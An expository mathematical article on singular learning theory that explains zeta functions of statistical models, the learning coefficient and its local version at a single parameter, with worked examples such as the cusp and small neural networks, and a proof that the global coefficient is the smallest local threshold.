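# Local zeta functions and the local learning coefficient: from the whole parameter space to the neighbourhood of one parameter

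## Background: the zeta function of a statistical model and its largest pole

Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe began in the late 1990s, studies models with redundant parameters. Neural networks are the best-known example. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the loss need not have a single lowest point with a quadratic bowl around it. The classical formulas assume such a bowl, so they give wrong answers for these models. Their complexity penalty depends on d, the number of parameters. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can be much smaller. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) treat λ as an effective dimension in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. The standard definition of λ uses a zeta function, a tool from complex analysis, to measure how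 the model departs from the truth.

### The model, the truth and the prior

The theory starts from three objects, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call the "model-truth-prior triplet" in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The model p(x|w) is a family of probability distributions over data x, one for each parameter w. The truth q(x) is the distribution that generates the data. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters, which the statistician chooses before seeing the data. The parameter ranges over a compact (closed and bounded) set W in d-dimensional space, such as a cube.

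The Kullback-Leibler divergence

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

is the average log-ratio between the truth and the model at w. It is zero exactly when the two agree and positive otherwise. The population loss L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx exceeds K(w) by the entropy of the truth, which does not depend on w, so K and L have the same minima. Nobody can compute either function in practice, because q is unknown. With n independent samples X_1, …, X_n one can compute the empirical loss L_n(w), the average of −log p(X_i|w), and this is what training reduces. For data that come as pairs of input and output, p and q become distributions of the output given the input, and squared error and cross-entropy are both instances of L_n.

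K_0 denotes the smallest value of K on W, and W_0 denotes the optimal set, the parameters where K takes that value. If K_0 = 0, some parameter reproduces the truth exactly, and statisticians call the truth realizable.

A network with one hidden unit shows what W_0 can look like. Let the model predict an output y as b·tanh(cx) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with b and c each between −1 and 1, and suppose that y is actually just the noise. This simplifies an example in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (Yamada and Watanabe, 2018). The model matches the truth when b = 0 or c = 0, so W_0 is a cross formed by the two coordinate axes within the square. Near W_0, K lies between two positive constant multiples of (bc)². At the centre of the cross, every second derivative of K is zero.

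Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls the truth regular for the model if W_0 is a single point and the matrix of second derivatives of L there, the Hessian, is positive definite. Every other case is singular, so regularity depends on both the model and the truth. If the outputs had followed ½·tanh(x/2), the same network would have had just two optimal parameters, (½, ½) and (−½, −½), each with a positive definite Hessian. Yamazaki (2012), in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy*, also counts such isolated points as regular, which is the useful convention for the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues apply "regular" to the model alone. They require that different parameters always give different distributions and that the Fisher information matrix (the Hessian of K, at a parameter that matches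 the truth) be positive definite everywhere. By that stricter definition, the network is singular under any truth.

### The free energy and the classical answer

A Bayesian learner weights every parameter by its prior density times the probability that parameter gives to the data. The total weight is the marginal likelihood Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, and the free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, which older papers call the stochastic complexity.

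The free energy is the running total of the learner's log loss on each new sample. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Hayashi, 2020) shows that F_{n+1} − F_n is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the next sample after seeing n samples. On average, this difference equals the entropy of the truth plus the generalization error, which is the divergence between the truth and the learner's prediction. So when the truth is realizable, a λ log n term in the free energy corresponds to a generalization error of about λ/n.

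For a regular model the growth of F_n follows from a Gaussian integral. Close to the optimal parameter w_0, K rises quadratically, so exp(−nK) is a bell of width about 1/√n in each of the d directions. Its volume shrinks like n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n. In full,

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + (d/2) log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded as n grows. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, consists of the first two terms with the fitted parameter in place of w_0. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, dates the proof of the (d/2) log n law to between 1920 and 1940.

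The bounded term contains half the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian. On the cross of the small network, the bell has no finite width in some direction, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Measuring how fast the integral shrinks there requires a different quantity.

### The zeta function and its poles

The zeta function of the triplet is

ζ(z) = ∫ (K(w) − K_0)^z φ(w) dw,

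with the integral over W and z a complex number. It converges whenever the real part of z is positive. For negative z the integrand blows up on the optimal set, and the interesting question is how negative z can become before the integral diverges.

One parameter is enough to see the mechanism. Let the model be a bell curve of variance 1 and mean w^k, for some whole number k ≥ 1, and let the true mean be 0. Then K(w) = w^(2k)/2. Drop the factor ½, take w in [−1, 1], and leave out the constant prior density. The integral of w^(2kz) is

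ζ(z) = 2/(2kz + 1).

This calculation is valid only when the real part of z exceeds −1/(2k), but the right-hand side is defined at every complex number except −1/(2k). For example, when k = 1 and z = −1, the integral of w^(−2) is infinite, while the formula gives −2. Replacing the integral with the formula is an example of analytic continuation, which extends a function beyond the region where its original definition works. Only one such extension is complex-differentiable everywhere except at isolated points where it blows up.

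Those points are the poles. Muta and Imaizumi define a function f to have a pole at s_0 if near that point f(s) = g(s)/(s − s_0)^m, where g is differentiable and non-zero at s_0 and m is a positive whole number, the order of the pole. Here the only pole is −1/(2k), and its order is 1. The learning coefficient λ is minus the largest pole, so λ = 1/(2k), and the multiplicity m is the order of that pole. With k = 1, K is quadratic and λ = ½, which is d/2 for one parameter. With k = 2, K is flatter near its minimum and λ = ¼; with k = 3, λ = ⅙. The factor ½ that was dropped from K multiplies ζ by 2^(−z), which is never zero or infinite, so it does not change the poles.

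The same steps work for the cross. With (bc)² in place of K, the integral over the square is a product of two one-parameter integrals, so ζ(z) = [2/(2z + 1)]². The pole is again −½, but now has order 2, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The main theorem of Yamada and Watanabe confirms that the true K gives the same values. By comparison, a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1 and m = 1.

In general K is not a simple power. But if K is real analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series, the zeta function still continues meromorphically to the whole complex plane, and all its poles are real, negative and rational. One proof uses resolution of singularities, a change of variables that turns K into a product of powers of coordinates. Another uses a differential equation for powers of K that involves the Bernstein-Sato polynomial. If the prior is positive on W_0, then λ is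 at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "uninformative" choice, does not meet this condition in a singular model because it vanishes at singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2.

Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. The sign of the exponent varies between papers. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, integrates K^(−z), so the poles are positive and λ is the smallest. Lin also defines a threshold for an ideal, which is a set of functions built from given generators. For the ideal associated with K, this threshold is 2λ.

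### Why one number governs volume and free energy

A second way to λ needs no complex numbers. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) − K_0 < ε, weighted by the prior, and let ε shrink. Then V(ε) behaves like a constant times

ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

In the one-parameter example, w^(2k) < ε exactly when |w| < ε^(1/(2k)). This interval has length 2ε^(1/(2k)), so the exponent is 1/(2k), as before. In a regular model, the corresponding set is roughly an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2). *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) starts from this comparison.

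For the cross, the area where (bc)² < ε is 4√ε·(1 − ½ log ε). At ε = 0.0001 this is about 0.22, or 5.6 per cent of the square, whereas the regular function b² + c² is below ε only in a disc of area 0.0003. The singular model therefore has far more nearly optimal parameters, and the ratio between the two areas grows as ε decreases because the singular model has a smaller λ.

In a singular model the free energy takes the form

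F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

For the cross, the two middle terms are ½ log n − log log n. With a million samples, they add up to about 4.3, compared with 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters, ignoring bounded terms.

All three readings come from one density. Let v(t) be the density of the values that K − K_0 takes when one draws w from the prior. Then

- the volume V(ε) is the integral of v(t) from 0 to ε;
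- the zeta function is the integral of t^z v(t), which is the Mellin transform of v;
- the integral of exp(−n(K − K_0)) over the prior is the integral of e^(−nt) v(t), which is the Laplace transform of v.

Suppose that near t = 0 the density behaves like t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1). Integrating from 0 to ε gives ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1), up to a constant. Multiplying the density by t^z and integrating from 0 to 1 gives (m−1)!/(z + λ)^m, which has a pole of order m at −λ. Multiplying by e^(−nt) instead cuts the integral off at t of about 1/n, and the result is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), whose negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. Yamazaki points out that the leading behaviour of any one of these functions determines that of the others. The largest pole gives the leading term because ε^λ shrinks most slowly when λ is smallest. The smaller poles matter less, but according to *On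 the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026), the volume has a complete expansion whose exponents come from the poles of the zeta function.

The Laplace transform contains K, while the free energy contains the empirical loss, which fluctuates with the sample. For realizable truths, Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* handles this difference by bounding the average free energy, after subtracting the entropy term, from above and below. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the empirical version of K with K itself gives an upper bound. The fluctuations are small enough near W_0 that replacing n with n/2 in that upper bound and subtracting a constant gives a lower bound. Halving n changes λ log n only by λ log 2, so the two bounds differ by a constant and have the same coefficient of log n.

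When the truth is not realizable, the argument also needs relatively finite variance. This means that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio log [p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)] is at most a fixed multiple of its mean, K(w) − K_0. The condition forces all optimal parameters to give the same distribution. It holds automatically for a realizable truth under the theory's other assumptions, but Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that the free energy grows by a different law where the condition fails.

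### Where the result came from

The mathematics is older than its use in statistics. Watanabe's 2024 review credits the zeta function to Gel'fand, and Hironaka published the resolution theorem in 1964. Watanabe (1999), *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, brought these ideas into learning theory. It contains the law λ log n − (m − 1) log log n and proves it using Sato's b-function, also called the Bernstein-Sato polynomial. The conference paper with the two bounds also worked out a network with two hidden tanh units and four parameters, again with pure noise as the truth. The network has λ = ⅔, compared with λ = 2 for a regular model of the same size. Watanabe (2001), *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, followed as a journal article. Most later work cites the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* for the definitions.

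Troiani and Murfet (2026) use Watanabe's expansion unchanged in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* to bound the length of the shortest descriptions of data, with λ as the coefficient of log n in the bound. In all of these results λ is defined for the whole parameter space W, although the poles of the zeta function arise only from the behaviour of K near the optimal set.

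## The threshold at a single point

Let P be a parameter in the optimal set, and write K for K − K_0, so that K(P) = 0. The integral of K^z over a small ball around P extends meromorphically to the whole complex plane, just as the global zeta function over W does, and the local threshold λ(P) is minus the largest pole of this extension. For the cross, K lay between constant multiples of a product of powers, so we could find the pole from one-parameter integrals. Most functions K do not have this form in the model's original coordinates, so computing λ(P) means finding coordinates in which they do.

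### The chart formula

Hironaka's resolution theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist. It supplies a new d-dimensional space and an analytic map g from that space onto a neighbourhood of P. The new space consists of overlapping coordinate patches, or charts, and g is one-to-one except above the zeros of K. Around each point Q that g sends to P there are coordinates u_1, …, u_d, all zero at Q, in which

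K(g(u)) = a(u) · u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

|g′(u)| = b(u) · |u_1|^(h_1) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d).

The second quantity is the Jacobian, the factor by which g rescales volume near u. The functions a and b are positive near Q, and the exponents k_j and h_j are nonnegative integers. K has even exponents because it is never negative.

To integrate K^z near P, substitute w = g(u). Apart from a and b, which stay between positive constants, the integrand becomes a product of powers |u_j|^(2k_j z + h_j). The integral of one such power from 0 to 1 is

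1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1),

which has a pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). If k_j = 0, the denominator does not contain z and there is no pole. The largest pole comes from the smallest ratio, so

λ(P) = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all points Q above P and all coordinates with k_j > 0. A large k_j means that K is very flat in that direction, which lowers the ratio. A large h_j means that g crushes volume there, which raises it.

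The multiplicity m(P) is the largest number of coordinates that attain the minimum at a single point Q. If two coordinates attain it at the same Q, their poles multiply to give a pole of order 2. Coordinates that attain it at different points don't raise the order, because the contributions of different charts add.

The same K has many resolutions, with different lists of ratios. The smallest ratio is the same in all of them, because it is minus the largest pole of an integral defined without charts. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) defines λ(P) by the chart formula, and this definition is sound because the smallest ratio does not depend on the resolution.

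### Two worked examples

Consider a network with one input x and one hidden unit with a squared activation, which computes w1·(w2 x)² for weights w1 and w2. If the observed outputs are pure Gaussian noise, K is a constant multiple of w1² w2⁴. This is already a product of powers, so g can be the identity and both Jacobian exponents are zero. The ratios are ½ for w1 and ¼ for w2, so λ = ¼ and m = 1 at the origin. Elsewhere on the axis w2 = 0, w1² is positive and λ is still ¼. Elsewhere on the axis w1 = 0, only w1² vanishes, so λ is ½.

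Lau and colleagues use the same function to illustrate volume scaling. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with w1² w2⁴ < ε is exactly 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), so both ratios appear as exponents and the smaller one dominates as ε shrinks. The network belongs to a family in Graziani (2026), *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*. If the hidden unit raises its input to the power r, the coefficient is 1/(2r) when the true function is zero and ½ when it is any other function the network computes at an interior parameter.

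The function K = (w1² − w2³)², for example, needs resolving. It arises, up to a factor of ½, from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w1² − w2³ when the true mean is 0. The optimal set is the curve w1² = w2³, which is smooth everywhere except at the origin, where its two halves meet in a sharp point called a cusp.

At every point of the curve except the cusp, the gradient of w1² − w2³ is nonzero, so this function can serve as a coordinate u. Then K = u², the Jacobian does not vanish, and λ = ½.

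The cusp can be resolved by blow-ups, each of which replaces a point with the line of all directions through it. In the plane, a blow-up amounts to two substitutions. The first, (w1, w2) = (u, uv), has Jacobian u, and v is a slope. The second, (w1, w2) = (uv, v), has Jacobian v and covers the one direction that the slope misses. Fadinger-Held and Windisch (2026), in *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities*, resolve w1² − w2³ in three blow-ups. Squaring the function doubles its exponents and halves the ratios, so the same three blow-ups work for K.

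Blowing up the origin gives two charts. The chart (u, uv) turns K into u⁴(1 − uv³)² with Jacobian u. The bracket equals 1 where u = 0, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/4 = ½. The chart (uv, v) turns K into v⁴(u² − v)² with Jacobian v. The line v = 0 again has ratio ½, but the parabola v = u² is tangent to that line at the origin, and a product of coordinate powers cannot have two tangent curves as its zeros.

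Blowing up the point of tangency gives two charts. In the first, the function becomes v⁶(u²v − 1)² with Jacobian v², so the ratio for the line v = 0 is 3/6 = ½. In the second, it becomes u⁶v⁴(u − v)² with Jacobian u²v. The zeros there are three lines through the origin, so they do not have normal crossings, which allow at most two lines through a point in the plane.

Blowing up that crossing as well gives two charts. In the first, the function becomes u¹²v⁴(1 − v)² with Jacobian u⁴v, and in the second, u⁶v¹²(u − 1)² with Jacobian u²v⁴. At most two factors vanish at any point of these charts, and where two do, their zero lines cross at an angle, so the resolution is complete. In the first chart, the three substitutions combine to w1 = u³v and w2 = u²v, and inserting these into (w1² − w2³)² confirms the first expression.

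| Where K vanishes in the resolved space | Exponent of K | Exponent of the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from the first blow-up | 4 | 1 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| Line from the second blow-up | 6 | 2 | 3/6 = 1/2 |
| Line from the third blow-up | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The curve itself | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The smallest ratio is 5/12 and no other ratio equals it, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1 at the cusp. Fadinger-Held and Windisch point out that a single blow-up already turns the cusp into a smooth curve. Stopping there would give λ = ½, because the ratio 5/12 appears only with the third blow-up.

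Volume scaling gives an independent check. Set w1 = ε^(1/4) s and w2 = ε^(1/6) t. Then K < ε becomes (s² − t³)² < 1, which does not involve ε, and the area element picks up the factor ε^(1/4) · ε^(1/6) = ε^(5/12). The region |s² − t³| < 1 extends to infinity along the curve, but its width shrinks like t^(−3/2), so its area is finite. The volume near the cusp is therefore a constant times ε^(5/12), to leading order. Along the rest of the curve the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2), so the cusp dominates as ε → 0, but only slowly, since the two powers differ by just a factor of ten at ε = 10^(−12).

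### What leaves the value unchanged

The definition of λ(P) uses a small ball without fixing its radius, and Lin proves that the radius doesn't matter once it is small enough. The points above P form a closed and bounded set, so finitely many charts cover them, and every ratio in the formula belongs to one of these points. Shrinking the ball removes only the outer parts of the charts and keeps a neighbourhood of each point above P, so the list of ratios doesn't change. How small the radius must be depends on P. The point (1, 1) on the cuspidal curve lies at distance √2 ≈ 1.41 from the cusp. A disc of radius 1.4 around it gives ½, but a disc of radius 1.5 contains the cusp and gives 5/12.

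The same lemma applies to the prior. Suppose that the prior density lies between two positive constants near P. For real z the integrand is never negative, so the integral with the prior lies between those constants times the integral without it. As z decreases, both integrals start to diverge at the same value of z and at the same rate, so they have the same pole there, with the same order. Similarly, any function that lies between two positive multiples of K near P has the same threshold as K, which is why (bc)² could replace the true divergence of the tanh network.

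A change of coordinates w = α(v), where α and its inverse are smooth, multiplies the integrand by the Jacobian of α. The Jacobian is positive and bounded near P, so it acts like a positive prior and does not change λ(P). Lau and colleagues want this property because two models that differ only in how their parameters are written should have the same complexity. The curvature of the loss, by contrast, depends on the coordinates. For example, if w = v/10, the second derivative in v is a hundredth of the one in w. According to *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026), λ(P) stays the same even if α is not differentiable, provided that α and its inverse stretch distances by at most a fixed factor.

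Graziani applies coordinate changes to networks whose activations are powers, so that the weights determine a polynomial. Let d be the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's symmetries, which are the rescalings of weights that leave the polynomial unchanged. Let P be a weight setting at which the network does not degenerate into a smaller one. If the derivative of the map from weights to polynomials has rank d at P, there are coordinates u_1, u_2, … near P in which the map keeps the first d and drops the rest. K is then comparable to u_1² + … + u_d², so λ(P) = d/2 and m = 1. If the rank is r < d, then λ(P) is at most (d + r)/4, which is less than d/2.

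Some singularities therefore do not affect λ. Two unrelated weight settings can give the same polynomial, so that two sheets of the set of computable functions cross there. Graziani proves that λ stays at d/2 at such a crossing as long as the rank is d at every weight setting that gives the polynomial. This holds because each local threshold depends only on the map near one setting. In one example with d = 8, where all these settings are known, λ is 4, as it is for a typical polynomial of that network.

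### Priors with zeros, and parameters on an edge

The inverse of the coordinate change has to be smooth as well. The substitution w = v³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse has infinite slope at 0. This substitution turns K = w² into v⁶, and with a uniform prior on v the threshold is 1/6 instead of 1/2. Both versions contain the same distributions, but a uniform prior on v puts far more mass near w = 0 than a uniform prior on w does. In terms of v, the uniform prior on w has density proportional to v², which gives a threshold of (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2.

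If K = w^(2k) and the prior is proportional to |w|^h near 0, the zeta function is a constant times 1/(2kz + h + 1), so λ rises from 1/(2k) to (h + 1)/(2k). A zero of the prior enters the formula in the same way as a zero of the Jacobian. With several parameters, whether a zero of the prior changes λ depends on the direction in which the prior vanishes. For K = w1² w2⁴, a prior proportional to |w1| raises the ratio of w1 from ½ to 1 and leaves λ at ¼. A prior proportional to |w2| raises the ratio of w2 from ¼ to ½, so λ = ½ with multiplicity 2. Lin's theory allows such priors and resolves their zeros together with those of K. Because Jeffreys' prior can vanish in this way, it can give a λ above the usual upper bound of d/2.

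The edge of the parameter space is the other exception. Cutting away part of a neighbourhood removes volume, so it can raise the local threshold but never lower it, and often leaves it unchanged. In the example w1² w2⁴, a straight wall along w2 = 0 halves every volume near the origin, but the threshold stays at ¼. Lin gives an example in which the shape of the edge matters, using the function xy² over two wedges that meet at the origin.

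- Over the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ ε, the integral of (xy²)^z is ε^(3z+2) / [(z + 1)(3z + 2)], so the threshold is ⅔.
- Over the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ ε, it is ε^(3z+2) / [(2z + 1)(3z + 2)], so the threshold is ½.

The function vanishes to second order on the line y = 0 and to first order on the line x = 0. The wedge y ≤ x has part of the line y = 0 as an edge, so its smallest ratio is the one for that line, ½. The wedge x ≤ y touches that line only at the corner, so its smallest ratio is ⅔, which comes from blowing up the corner.

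Lin considers this important for model selection, since a simple model's parameter space often lies on the boundary of a more complex model's, as when one weight in a mixture of two distributions is zero. Boundaries also matter for networks with rescaling symmetries. Multiplying the weights in one layer and dividing those in the next by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so the optimal set is unbounded and meets the boundary of any bounded parameter space. Graziani therefore must impose the rank condition on boundary parameters as well. If the rank drops only at boundary parameters, the coefficient depends on the shape of the boundary there.

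### What can be computed exactly

For many functions, λ can be found from a drawing instead of by blow-ups. The Newton polygon of K is the convex hull of the points (a, b) for every monomial w1^a w2^b that occurs in K, together with everything above and to the right of these points. If the diagonal enters the polygon at (t, t), the candidate for λ at the origin is 1/t. For w1² w2⁴, the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so the candidate is 1/4. For the cusp, the boundary runs from (4, 0) to (0, 6) and the diagonal meets it at t = 12/5, so the candidate is 5/12.

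The polygon determines how large a box around the origin can be while K stays at most of order ε on it. If the sides of the box shrink like ε^p and ε^q, its area is of order ε^(p+q). Every monomial of K is at most of order ε on the box if ap + bq ≥ 1 for every marked point (a, b). The smallest p + q that satisfies these conditions is 1/t, so λ is at most 1/t. For the cusp, p = ¼ and q = ⅙. Lin proves that λ = 1/t under a non-degeneracy condition, and the theorem extends to more variables and to priors that vanish like monomials.

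Equality fails when K stays small along a curve that no axis-parallel box can follow. Lin's example is (w1 + w2)² + w2⁴. The largest such box on which K < ε has sides of order ε^(1/2), which would give λ = 1. But K < ε also holds on a strip along the line w1 = −w2, about ε^(1/4) long and ε^(1/2) wide, so λ = ¾. The polygon gives the correct λ when w1 + w2 is used as a coordinate.

In two variables a substitution of this kind always exists. Varchenko began this line of work in 1976, and later authors extended it to all analytic functions of two variables. The method shifts w2 by a power series in w1, or w1 by a power series in w2, and then reads λ off the new polygon, but the power series can be infinite. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, turn the method into an algorithm that always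 stops. It takes the terms of K on each edge of the polygon, sets one variable to 1 and examines the roots of the resulting polynomial. If no root has a multiplicity above t, λ is 1/t. Otherwise the algorithm shifts a variable to follow the root whose multiplicity is too high and draws a new polygon.

Without a stopping rule, the procedure would never end for the function (w2 − w1 − w1w2)². The function vanishes on the smooth curve w2 = w1/(1 − w1) = w1 + w1² + w1³ + …, and each shift removes one term of the series. t takes the values 1, 4/3, 3/2 and so on, approaching 2, while the root keeps multiplicity 2, so the test fails every time. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that (d_y + ½)·d_x shifts are enough, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of the polynomial in its two variables. If the test still fails after that many shifts, λ is one over the multiplicity of the root. In this example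 the bound is 5 shifts and λ = ½, the correct value for the square of a function with a smooth zero curve.

They try the algorithm on networks with power activations that apply the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer. The matrix has entries θ1 + θ2, θ1² (twice) and θ2², and the true function is zero. K depends on the distribution of the inputs, so they replace it with the sum of the squared coefficients of the output polynomials, which equals K up to bounded factors. With one layer this sum is (θ1 + θ2)² + 2θ1⁴ + θ2⁴, close to Lin's example, and λ is again ¾. When the activation squares its input, λ is 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124 at depths two to five. All twelve values they computed fit the formula 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)) for depth L and activation power r. Repeating the layer makes the origin a more degenerate zero, so by this measure deeper networks are simpler there. The five-layer case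 with r = 2 took 220 seconds, mostly to expand the polynomial, and three of the fifteen cases did not finish within an hour. Exact values like these can also be used to calibrate the sampling estimates that larger networks require.

The algorithm applies only to models with two free parameters, although these may be two weights of a larger network with the others frozen. It also requires a polynomial with rational coefficients that matches K up to bounded factors, and there is no recipe for finding one for general activation functions. The point P must be at the origin, and if P has irrational coordinates, moving it there can make some of the polynomial's coefficients irrational. Adapting the algorithm to that case is an open problem.

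The method of shifts does not extend beyond two variables, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for the real threshold that avoids resolution. Algebraists can compute the complex threshold, which allows complex parameters, as minus the largest root of the Bernstein-Sato polynomial. Minus the real threshold is also a root, but not always the largest. For w1² + w2² + w3², the roots are −1 and −3/2. The complex zeros form a surface and produce the ratio 1, but the only real zero is the origin. Jaudon explains that only the parts of the resolution that contain real points count towards the real threshold, so it is 3/2, the regular value for three parameters. Hironaka's resolution procedure works in every dimension, but the best known bound on the amount of computation it needs grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

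The remaining option is to treat one family of functions at a time. Jaudon has a closed formula for functions of two variables whose zero set is a single branch. If the curve has the form w2 = t^m, w1 = t^n + higher powers, with m smaller than n and not a divisor of it, the threshold is 1/m + 1/n. The cusp has m = 2 and n = 3, which gives 5/6, or 5/12 when the function is squared. Kosta and Windisch (2024), in *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, obtain exact thresholds and multiplicities for products of linear functions in any number of variables. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) organises repeated blow-ups as a tree of charts. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, apply Lin's algebraic methods to a standard model that explains correlations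 through a few hidden variables.

Kurumadani's formula applies at many points where the optimal set is smooth. It applies, for example, to a mixture of two binomial distributions, each with two trials, when the truth is a single binomial with success probability ½. The model has three parameters, and the optimal set near P is a line. Blowing up the line instead of the point gives the ratios 1 and ¾, so λ(P) = ¾, half the regular value of 3/2.

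Lin shows that the exact coefficient improves an estimate of the log marginal likelihood on real data, a table of 132 patients with schizophrenia sorted by length of hospital stay and how often relatives visited. The model has nine parameters, and its coefficient at the best-fitting distribution is 7/2, whereas the Bayesian information criterion uses 9/2, half the number of parameters. The exact log marginal likelihood is −273.2. The criterion gives −280.8, and the formula with 7/2 gives −275.9.

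Computer algebra systems can carry out the blow-ups when the polynomial is small. Fadinger-Held and Windisch used Macaulay2 on a polynomial in 2n variables that measures the error of averaging n fuel-economy figures instead of dividing total distance by total fuel. On an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, they obtained the threshold for n = 3 and n = 4, but the calculation for n = 5, with ten variables, was infeasible.

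## Why the global coefficient is the smallest local one, and what a neighbourhood picks up

The learning coefficient λ comes from an integral over the whole parameter space W, and the local threshold λ(P) comes from an integral over a small ball around one optimal parameter P. The coefficient λ is the smallest value that λ(P) takes on the optimal set. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues define the global threshold as this minimum. Lin proves the equality from the zeta function, and the same proof gives the coefficient of a ball of any size.

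### The minimum rule

Lin orders the pairs (λ, m) so that one pair is smaller than another if its λ is smaller, or if the two λ are equal and its m is larger. This order matches the free energy, because for large n the smaller pair gives the smaller value of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The pair of the whole space is the smallest of the pairs (λ(P), m(P)). On the cross, where K behaves like (bc)², λ(P) is ½ at every optimal point, but m(P) is 2 at the centre and 1 elsewhere, so the global pair is (½, 2), the pair at the centre.

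The proof cuts the integral into small pieces. As before, K stands for K − K_0. Around each point of W, take a neighbourhood so small that shrinking it further would not change the threshold there. W is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Let P_1, …, P_N be their centres. Next choose smooth non-negative functions σ_1, …, σ_N that add up to 1 everywhere on W, with σ_i positive at P_i and zero outside the i-th neighbourhood. Such a family is a partition of unity, a standard device for splitting an integral without creating sharp edges. It gives

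ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z σ_1(w) φ(w) dw + … + ∫ K(w)^z σ_N(w) φ(w) dw.

If K is positive at P_i, then K lies between two positive constants on a small neighbourhood of P_i, so the i-th integral converges for every z and has no poles. Only optimal parameters therefore contribute poles. If K(P_i) = 0, the i-th integral is a local zeta function with prior σ_i φ, and its largest pole is −λ(P_i), of order m(P_i). Zeros of a prior can change a threshold, but the zeros of σ_i near the edge of its neighbourhood do not, because every ratio in the chart formula for this neighbourhood already belongs to a point above P_i, where σ_i is positive.

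The leading poles of the terms cannot cancel in the sum ζ the way the poles of 1/(z + ½) and −1/(z + ½) do. For real z slightly to the right of −λ, every term is a convergent integral of a non-negative function, so it is non-negative. A term that behaves like c/(z + λ)^m near the pole must therefore have c > 0, and positive coefficients cannot add up to zero. So the largest pole of ζ is the largest pole among the terms, and its order is the highest order it has in any term.

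Because the integrand is nonnegative for real z, the leading poles from different regions cannot cancel, but later poles can. With K = w² on [−1, 1] and prior density (1 + w)/2, the half with w > 0 contributes ½[1/(2z + 1) + 1/(2z + 2)], and the half with w < 0 contributes ½[1/(2z + 1) − 1/(2z + 2)]. The poles at −½ add up, while the poles at −1 cancel. The formula for the left half can be negative near z = −1 because the integral diverges for real z ≤ −½, so the formula no longer equals the integral there.

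So far the minimum is only over the N chosen centres. To include any other optimal parameter Q, we add a small neighbourhood of Q to the cover and repeat the argument. This does not change ζ or its leading pole, so the pair of W cannot be larger than the pair at Q.

A volume argument makes it plausible, without complex analysis, that the global coefficient is the smallest local one. The volume V(ε) is at least the volume inside any one neighbourhood and at most the sum of the volumes inside all N neighbourhoods. In a finite sum of terms like ε^(λ_i), the term with the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks.

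Finiteness is essential here. Let K = (bc − 1)² on the whole plane, which a linear network with two weights gives when the true slope is 1. Every point of the hyperbola bc = 1 has threshold ½. For each b > 0, K < ε holds for c in an interval of length 2√ε/b, and the integral of 1/b up to infinity diverges. So V(ε) is infinite for every ε, and no exponent describes it.

### What a ball picks up

Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient at a local minimum w* of the population loss by restricting the model to a closed ball B around w*. The ball must contain no parameter with a lower loss than w*. If V is the prior mass of the ball, the restricted prior is φ/V, and the local zeta function is

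ζ(z, w*) = ∫_B (K(w) − K(w*))^z φ(w)/V dw.

The closed ball B is also a bounded set with an analytic boundary, so the minimum rule holds with B in place of W. The coefficient of the ball is the smallest threshold among its minimisers, the points of B with the same loss as w*. The threshold of a minimiser on the edge of the ball is computed using only the part of its neighbourhood inside the ball.

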